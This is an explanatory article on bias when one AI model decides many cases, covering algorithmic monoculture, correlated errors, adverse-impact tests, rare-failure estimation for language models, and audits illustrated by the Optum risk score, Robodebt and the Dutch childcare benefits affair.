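# Why AI decisions may need closer inspection than human decisions: bias when one model decides many cases

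## What does it mean for one model to make many decisions?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a visit from a tax inspector. The AI model they use is a mathematical rule, usually fitted to past data, that turns the details of a case into a score, a label or a piece of text. People used to make nearly all of these decisions, and a large employer or agency needed many people to do so. Now one model can handle all of an organisation's cases, and other organisations can use the same model, so any bias in its decisions recurs wherever it is used. Researchers disagree about whether this justifies inspecting AI decisions more closely than human ones.

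Suppose a thousand hiring managers each review a hundred applications. Every manager uses some good criteria, such as relevant experience. Some also use bad ones. One marks down applicants with foreign surnames, and another marks down mothers. Managers also use arbitrary criteria. One may prefer rowers, and another may reject any CV longer than two pages. An applicant rejected for a three-page CV can still apply to a manager who doesn't mind the length.

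If one screening model replaces the thousand managers, it too will have a mixture of good, bad and arbitrary criteria, since no selection rule is perfect. The mixture may well be better than the average manager's, but every application will face the same one. If the model marks down three-page CVs, it does so across all hundred thousand applications, and an applicant with a three-page CV has no other screener to try. Some philosophers think this wrongs the applicant even if the rule itself is harmless.

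### Three kinds of sharing

The phrase "one model" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who is in a position to notice a fault.

In the simplest arrangement, a single organisation runs all its cases through one model, usually because it has too many for its staff to handle. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4 million applications screened by one vendor, reports an average of 2,404 applications per position. A fault in the model affects only that organisation's decisions, and the organisation holds the records that would reveal it.

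One vendor can serve many organisations. More than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from the assessment company HireVue by May 2023, as did eight of the ten biggest federal agencies in the US, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Clients of one vendor don't necessarily share a model, though. Pymetrics, the vendor in their own study, had applicants play online games and trained models for its clients, using at least 50 of a client's current employees in the role as examples of success. Even so, 42 of its models screened applicants at more than one company, and an applicant whom one of these models rejected at one company was rejected at the others too. The separate models also shared twelve games, which were the same for every position, and all drew their contrasting examples from random profiles in the vendor's own database. Each client sees only its own applicants, so hardly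 anyone except the vendor can see a pattern that runs across clients.

Products from different vendors can also be built on the same base model. A base model is a large language model that has only been trained to predict text; later training, called post-training, turns it into a model that follows instructions. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and many others build on them. Two rival screening tools may have different names, prices and instructions but still send each CV to the same underlying model, while the employers who buy them believe they have chosen independently. Tools that share a base model may share faults, but this isn't certain, because their instructions and post-training may change their behavior a good deal, and the size of that change has to be measured.

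Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The opposite is polyculture. A company that uses one model for all its vacancies is not a monoculture in this sense, but if it is the only big employer in a town, the effect on applicants there might be similar.

### Bias, noise and correlated errors

Bias is a systematic tilt in decisions for or against a group or kind of case, and it does not average out over many decisions. Noise is unsystematic variation between decisions that should be alike.

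Suppose managers score applicants out of 100, and two applicants with equally good records both deserve a 70. One gets 58 and the other 81 because of noise, the scatter of the managers' scores around the right value, which has a typical deviation of 10 points. If the scores are independent, the typical deviation of their average is 10 divided by the square root of the number of scores, or about 0.3 points for a thousand scores. Now suppose every manager also has a bias and takes 3 points off for a gap in employment. The average score of equally good applicants with such a gap settles at 67, and collecting more scores does not remove the 3-point error.

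Whether a quirk counts as bias or noise depends on whose decisions are pooled. If a manager rejects every three-page CV, that is a bias within that manager's decisions. Across a thousand managers, some of whom prefer long CVs, the same quirk is part of the noise. If a model with that quirk replaces them all, it becomes a bias again, now across a hundred thousand applications. A prejudice that most managers share is a bias in both their individual and pooled decisions, and a model without it would be an improvement.

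Different deciders' errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose two employers consider the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each wrongly rejects 100. If their errors are independent, both will reject about 10 of the same people, a tenth of a tenth of the applicants. If both reject 60 of the same people, their errors are correlated. If both use one model with the same information and the same cut-off, they will reject the same 100 people. Each employer still makes 100 errors, so an inspector who looked at only one of them would see no difference. Even perfectly correlated errors can fall evenly across sexes, ethnic groups and any other groups the law protects.

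### Selection rate, impact ratio and adverse impact

US regulators developed a standard way to measure gaps between groups in all kinds of hiring. A group's selection rate is the share of its applications that get the favourable decision. If a model recommends 240 of 400 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants for a position, their selection rates are 60% and 45%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

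Adverse impact, by the guidance of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Bommasani and colleagues apply it, requires two things together. The impact ratio must be below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule"), and the gap must be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to luck. The usual test divides the gap by the variation one would expect if both groups had the same underlying rate. In the example the model recommends 285 of 500 applicants overall, a pooled rate of 0.57, so that

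z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.7

This z is above the threshold of 1.96, so the position shows adverse impact. With only 80 White and 20 Black applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would drop to about 1.2 and an inspector could no longer rule out chance. In this respect, a model that handles many cases is easier to check than a manager who handles few.

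Adverse impact justifies a closer look but does not by itself establish bias. The ratio does not account for whether the applicants in the two groups were equally qualified. It also compares only the groups that somebody thought to record, so it would miss a bias based on CV length, which nobody records.

### What inspection covers

Inspection can happen before, during or after a model's use, and an individual can also trigger it.

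Testing a model before use, by running it on trial cases or examining how its developers built it, can catch faults before they harm anyone. But the trial cases may not resemble the people who later apply. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless found adverse impact at some positions when they examined the company's record of real decisions.

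The second form of inspection is to audit that record by comparing how different groups fared in the decisions a system has already made. The strength of this method is that the people in the record are real, but the decisions have taken effect before the audit. An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and only 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had stated their race.

Monitoring repeats the same calculations throughout the system's use. Suppose a group's impact ratio falls from 0.92 in January to 0.78 by June because the vendor has updated the model or an advertising campaign has changed who applies. Someone who checks every month can stop the system that summer, whereas a yearly audit might not find the problem until December.

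A person affected by a decision can appeal it by asking for a reason or a second look. An appeal can correct a single case but is poor at exposing a pattern. An applicant who is told only "no" cannot tell that the same model has rejected several hundred similar people, and a clerk who handles appeals one by one may not notice either, so someone has to pool the appeals to find the pattern.

Human decision-makers also face rough versions of these checks. A new manager serves a probation period, a personnel department may review the hiring figures, a superior monitors the manager's work, and a rejected applicant can complain. Comparing human decisions with AI decisions therefore means comparing how much inspection each receives, and what kind.

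### How widely organisations use such models in 2026

Official statistics count the firms that use AI rather than the decisions it makes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey answered by about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those approached. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Large firms also make more decisions about people. Human resources was one of the 15 functions in the survey, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026), but the most common uses were in marketing, strategy and information technology. In the European Union, the share of businesses that use AI for any purpose rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0%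 in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

The best current source on hiring is SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in HR and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. More than half of all respondents (54%) had no AI in HR and no plans for any that year. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so the figures are accurate to within a few percentage points at best. They also combine interview scheduling, which involves no decision about a candidate, with résumé screening and candidate matching, which do and which SHRM lists among the common uses. In the same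 survey, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments, and organisations that have not checked whether their tools work have probably not checked their impact ratios either.

Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure of over 90% for US employers that screen or rank applicants with algorithms, far above SHRM's 27%. The two figures very likely measure different things, since an old keyword filter is an algorithm but few personnel managers would call it AI.

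Estimates of how often AI rejects people on its own vary even more. Nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in hiring, but only 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to a Resume Genius survey reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), based on a survey of 1,000 HR employees, put the use of AI in hiring decisions at 73%. But 65% of its respondents said that AI automatically rejects applicants before any human looks, as reported in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). The wording of the questions must explain much of the gap between 6% and 65%. Both companies also sell help with résumés, and stand to gain if job seekers believe that a machine reads them first. The volume of applications does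 push employers toward automated screening. In Ireland, only one application in 20 reaches an interview, and AI filters reject the vast majority, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026).

Governments also use AI. The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total is a poor guide to how many people are affected. For example, NASA reported 425 uses but decides few people's benefits. Uses that the government classes as "high-impact" must meet minimum risk-management practices, but FedScoop found that agencies differ substantially in how they disclose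 them.

### More inspection per decision-maker, or per decision?

The claim that AI needs more inspection than people can mean more inspection per decision-maker or more per decision, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude the other. In the earlier example, a thousand managers each handle a hundred applications. If a reviewer spends one hour a year on each manager, that makes 1,000 hours of inspection for 100,000 decisions, or 36 seconds per decision. If a model then takes over all 100,000 decisions and auditors spend 200 hours a year on it, the model gets 200 times as much inspection as each manager did, but each decision gets about 7 seconds, a fifth of what it got before.

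Inspecting one model more closely than one human decision-maker is fairly easy to defend, even if the model is no worse than the person. The model decides more cases, so a fault in it does more harm and fixing it does more good. A print shop proofreads a plate more carefully than any single sheet for the same reason.

Scale alone does not justify more inspection per decision. If anything, it justifies less, since a single audit of a model covers every case the model handles. The argument for giving each decision more than its old 36 seconds needs another premise. Correlated errors might do more harm than the same number of scattered ones, or the informal checks that catch a manager's faults might miss a model's. Or 36 seconds might always have been too little, in which case the managers should have had more inspection too.

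## Why is one shared bias a different risk from many separate ones?

On average, a bias that one model applies to every case harms a group as much as the separate biases of many people, if the average size of the bias is the same. But sharing the bias changes how far the total harm can be from that average and how the harm is distributed among individuals.

### How much of a bias averages out

Suppose n deciders each handle the same number of cases, and each has some bias against a group, measured as the gap in percentage points between the group's selection rate and everyone else's. The standard deviation of these gaps, s, is the typical distance of one decider's gap from the average gap. The correlation between any two deciders' gaps, r, is 0 if one decider's gap doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if their gaps always deviate from the average together and by the same amount.

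The bias of the whole system is the average of the n gaps. The variance of a sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of rs². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so its variance by n²:

variance of the average gap = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

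The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of deciders grows, but the first does not change. The standard deviation therefore approaches s√r, and adding more deciders cannot lower it below that.

Suppose 100,000 members of a group apply for jobs, and the gap in selection rates against them averages 2 percentage points across managers, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a thousand independent managers each take a hundred of the applications, the standard deviation of their average gap is 5/√1,000, or about 0.158 points, so the group loses 2,000 selections, give or take 158. If one model takes all the applications, and its gap comes from the same distribution as a manager's, the expected loss is still 2,000 selections, but the standard deviation is 5,000. If that distribution is a bell curve, there is a 34% chance that the model favours the group and a 16% chance that the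 group loses more than 7,000 selections. With independent managers, the chance of losing more than 2,500 is below one in a thousand.

But managers are not independent, because people pick up the same stereotypes and learn the job from one another. If r is 0.2, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2,240 selections for the thousand managers, which is fourteen times the figure for independent managers and nearly half the model's. So even a fairly low correlation removes most of the averaging that a large staff seems to offer.

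The assumption that a model's gap is a random draw from the managers' gaps may also be wrong. A model fitted to the past decisions of all thousand managers would learn something close to their average, so its gap would more likely be near 2 points than near 12. But its developers may make mistakes that no manager would have made. The figure of 5,000 depends on a model being as unpredictable as one person.

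Real employers differ enough for the formula to matter. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

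If women sent 100,000 applications evenly across 108 independent companies with such gaps, the differences would nearly cancel, leaving a deviation of about 260 contacts. If all 108 copied one company's practice, the deviation would be 2,700, and a labour market that had treated the sexes about equally would probably favour one of them. For race, the outcome would be more lopsided. Kline and colleagues could not rule out that every company favours white names at least slightly. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so a copied practice would usually be fairly mild but occasionally very bad.

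These companies are not independent either. Industry explains about half of the variation in both gaps, so the gaps at two companies in the same industry have a correlation of roughly 0.5. If a woman applies only within one industry, the average gap she faces has a standard deviation of at least 1.9 points (2.7 × √0.5), however many companies she applies to.

The spread in losses raises expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of lost selections. If every lost selection does the same harm, the spread adds nothing. But harm may grow faster, because a group that loses 7,000 jobs in one region also loses the contacts and experience that would have helped its later applicants. For illustration, if harm grows with the square of the losses, expected harm is the square of the average loss plus the variance. That is about 4 million units for independent managers (2,000² + 158²), 9 million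 for managers with a correlation of 0.2, and 29 million for the single model. The model is then about three times as harmful as the realistic, correlated managers, with the same expected number of lost selections. If harm rose less steeply, the ratio would be closer to one.

### What it means for one applicant

Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers and each has a 50% chance of rejecting them. If the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten employers use the same model with the same information and cut-off, they all make the same decision, so the chance of ten rejections is 50%. Out of 1,000 such applicants, about one would be rejected by every employer in the first case, compared with about 500 in the second.

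The employers accept 5,000 applications either way, but nearly everybody gets a few acceptances when the decisions are independent, while half the applicants get ten each under the shared model. A person can usually take only one job, so most of those ten acceptances are of little use.

Systemic rejection means being turned down by every organisation one applies to. The 0.1% is its baseline, the rate to expect if the organisations' decisions were statistically independent. Separate human deciders would exceed this baseline too, because they see the same strengths and weaknesses in an applicant. Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, and every employer rejects 30% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones. The overall rejection rate is still 50%, and the employers still decide separately, but the rate of systemic rejection is (0.3¹⁰ + 0.7¹⁰)/2, or 1.4%. That is fourteen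 times the baseline without any shared model or any error, which makes the rates that Bommasani and colleagues measured among pymetrics applicants harder to interpret.

### Why separate deciders can still fail together

Engineers have long dealt with correlated failures in machinery. A nuclear power station has several pumps for the same job, so that cooling continues if one breaks. The spare pumps are of little use if whatever breaks the first also breaks the rest, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for this, the beta-factor model, splits a pump's probability of failure, Q, into (1 − β)Q for causes that affect only that pump and βQ for causes that make all the pumps fail at once.

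Suppose each of three pumps fails once in 100 demands, and any one of them is enough to cool the reactor. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands. If β is 0.1, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.01)³ + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or once in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the shared part, and a fourth or fifth pump would hardly reduce it, just as more managers cannot push the spread of their average bias below s√r. An applicant who needs one acceptance from several employers is in the same position as the power station. A fault in a model that all the employers use is the shared part.

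The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed model for its own risk assessments, with separate estimates for causes that disable exactly two components, exactly three and so on. Its handbook lists four things that can link components so that they fail together: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. The NRC also warns that components from different manufacturers may still share a design. In 1998 at the Sequoyah plant, the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps of a backup water system both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Similarly, two rival screening tools built on the same base model share a part that could make both fail.

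Components are less likely to fail from a shared cause when they are farther apart. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database holds 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, and in a preliminary review only about 10% of them involved similar components in different reactor units.

Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would have independent errors. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random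 tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran one million more tests on each version and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly checked program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

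The shared failures occurred at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Some came from simple gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of the two. Four students assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases on a machine with limited precision. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Hiring managers presumably also find the same applicants hard to judge, and if so, their errors would be correlated even if they never met.

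Separate versions were still worth having. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three versions picked at random would have gone wrong on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for an average version alone, a reduction of about 95%. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have gone wrong on about 1 test in a million.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result extends to other software or that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*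 that for software on which lives depend, no experiment can confirm independence at the very low failure rates required, and that the arguments for simply assuming it are too weak.

People are trying the idea again because language models have made code easy to produce. They have started to generate many versions from one specification, according to the software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If a single language model writes all the versions, there is less reason to treat them as independent than there was for the students' programs. Using several language models may help, but how much depends on how far their errors overlap.

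### What an inspection is worth

Suppose an organisation can pay for an audit of a decider, human or machine, at the start of the year. The value of the audit is the harm it prevents on average:

value = chance of a fault × chance that the audit catches it × share of cases wronged × number of cases × harm per case

Suppose a model and a manager each have a 5% chance of a fault that causes wrong decisions in 2% of their cases, at a cost of $500 each, and an audit catches half of such faults. For a model that decides a million cases a year, the audit is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 × $500 = $250,000. For a manager who decides 200 cases a year, it is worth $50.

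Handling a million cases would take 5,000 such managers, and inspecting them all would also be worth $250,000. The audit is worth 25 cents per decision in both cases, so scale alone supports more inspection per system but not per decision.

A model may get more inspection than human managers simply because it costs less to audit, even when the expected harm is the same. If 5,000 managers cause an expected $500,000 of harm a year, or $100 each, and auditing each one takes a day's work at $400, no single manager is worth auditing. The organisation leaves them all alone, and the harm continues. If one model causes the same expected harm, a $100,000 audit that prevents half of it comes out $150,000 ahead. The organisation would then spend 10 cents per decision inspecting the model and nothing inspecting the managers.

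The result depends on the assumptions. A faulty manager with 200 cases wrongs only four people a year, and an auditor may well miss the fault. If the chance of catching it is one in ten, the audit is worth $10. If managers' faults are correlated, auditing a few managers provides evidence about the others and is worth more than the formula gives. If harm grows faster than the number of people wronged, 25 cents per decision is too low for the model. Only this last possibility could justify closer inspection of each AI decision.

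### What a clean test leaves open

When faults are rare, an audit may catch fewer than half of them. Suppose testers run a model on 10,000 cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, or about e^(−10,000p), which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. So the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but they cannot say that it is zero. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

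A manager who decides 200 cases a year and fails in 3 of every 10,000 would fail about once in 17 years. A model with the same failure rate would fail 30,000 times in 100 million decisions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots, predicting that events developers never saw in testing will become prominent once the public uses a model.

Most published safety tests use far fewer than 10,000 cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to suites of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers from language models. The largest suite it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful answers to any of them could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.14%, or one in 701. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on a suite of 313. Getting that chance below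 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts.

A bias can be harder to rule out than these figures suggest, because its failures may all fall on one small group. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test cases are applicants returning to work after a long illness. Even if the model fails on none of those 100, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as about 3%. If the group makes up 1% of the 100 million real cases, all 30,000 failures could fall on it. With some biases, no single decision looks wrong, so an inspector has no failures to count and has to compare outcome rates between groups instead.

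To rule out a failure rate ten times lower, testers need ten times as many cases. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from small tests. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query may get a harmless answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this randomness to estimate each query's chance of getting a harmful answer, even where none had appeared. They found that the largest of these chances grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises.

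Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, it reaches about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000, a chance of 1 in 460, and about 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, a chance of 1 in 60. A test that produces no harmful answers can therefore be used to predict that some query will produce one fairly often. The actual method fits the trend to the ten riskiest test queries rather than to two points.

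Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of trials, forecasts of the single riskiest query were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that found no failures would not have given an estimate by itself. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and all the queries came from the same source, whereas a screening model's applicants change with every new vacancy and advertisement. The study looked at dangerous instructions and power-seeking choices, so the method's accuracy for biased selection is unknown.

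Testing a model once on each request can miss much of its risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each one according to how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. This matched the estimates from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a good result on one wording may not carry over to another.

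In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated the rates of failures that safety training had made rare. They reversed the training's effect on the model's word probabilities, going beyond the model's original state until the failure was common enough to measure, then extrapolated back to the trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labelled outputs were enough for failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The method requires the model's full word probabilities from before and after the training. The developer has these, as does anyone auditing a model with public parameters, but an employer who buys a closed screening tool does not.

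### One fix for every later case

When many decisions come from one model, a single change to the model can correct a fault in all its later decisions. If a model decides a million cases a year and a fault makes it treat 2% of people unfairly, it harms about 1,670 people a month. Finding and fixing the fault after three months instead of twelve would spare 15,000 people. If 5,000 managers had the same fault, their employer would have to find it in each of them, persuade them to change, and repeat the process with every new recruit.

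Centralisation also seems to help when people make the decisions. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that replied to applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign that a central office ran the recruiting. This is only a correlation, and such companies may differ in other ways, but a central office is easier to train and watch than hundreds of branch managers.

Correcting a model can also introduce a new fault that affects everyone at once. A clean record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one, so the count of failure-free tests has to restart. The correction also doesn't change past decisions. In the example, the model has already wrongly rejected 5,000 people by the time the inspector finds the fault, and they stay rejected unless someone reopens their cases.

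## What happened when a single system was wrong about thousands of people?

The harm a faulty system does depends on how long the fault lasts. In four well-documented cases, the faults lasted anywhere from four days to at least six years. Two of the systems involved machine learning, meaning their developers fitted them to past data. The other two applied fixed rules that officials had written.

### A health-risk score that predicted cost

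Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). At the hospital they studied, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the case went to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

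The score came from a machine-learning model that used insurance claims and did not use race. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they made the mistake of training it to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need. The US health system spends an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible reasons such as poor transport, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts costs accurately will rate Black patients as healthier than they are.

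At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospital's data covered about 100,000 patient-years, of which 3% were above the cutoff, so the fairer ranking would have meant roughly 860 more automatic referrals of Black patients at one hospital in three years.

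Nobody has counted how many patients missed out nationwide. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Rival products may well have had the same fault. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

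The hospital's scores went back to 2013, and the product was still in use when the study appeared in October 2019, so the fault lasted at least about six years. The doctors who reviewed cases did little to correct it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

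Outside researchers found the fault because one hospital had given them the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. An outcome audit, which compares the real decisions given to different groups, could have found it years earlier, but only if the auditor had measured health. The model looked fair when judged by cost, since at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. A paired test, which submits the same case twice with one detail changed, would have found nothing if that detail was race, because the model never received the patient's race.

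UnitedHealth Group, which sold the model, defended it by pointing out that the researchers had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The researchers and the manufacturer retrained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, a technically simple fix that cut the excess of 48,772 conditions by 84%, to 7,758.

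### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme assessed whether people had been overpaid welfare and demanded the excess back. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because each payment depended on what they earned that fortnight. The scheme instead divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains. If the person had reported less, the system raised a debt.

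Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefits. In the second half, the student earns nothing, claims benefits and correctly reports zero income. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging works only for people with stable earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it suits students particularly badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

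The scheme applied a fixed rule, simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator, and used no machine learning. Automation let it handle more cases because staff no longer had to look at each one. The inquiry's report found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

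The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million, according to the Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* (2022). Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, but that count may include people whose debts didn't depend on averaging.

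The scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019, although government lawyers had identified the problem before it started. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. There is no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, at the time. But in January 2015, Human Services also told its own minister in a brief that the law might need to change.

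Recipients found the fault too, since they knew what they had earned. Some appealed, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the formula stayed in place for everyone else. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

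Before launch, a legal check or a trial on a few hundred old cases for which the department had payslips would have stopped the scheme, if anyone had acted on the results. After launch, someone could have reviewed the appeals together. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunals' first-instance decisions and setting up a system to bring important tribunal cases to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended that the government open its algorithms to independent experts and consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions.

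Officials and ministers bear most of the blame for Robodebt, because they chose the rule and kept it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving a second settlement, Beach (2026) describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". The first settlement no longer stood because the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's costs so far at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the total it had unlawfully claimed.

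### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits and checks claims for mistakes and fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how the office chose which claims to check, using a model that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model was self-learning, but people chose the information it received, including nationality.

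The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the tax office's use of data on dual nationality (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The tax office did not need this data to assess claims, fight organised fraud or classify risks, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a register of privacy fines.

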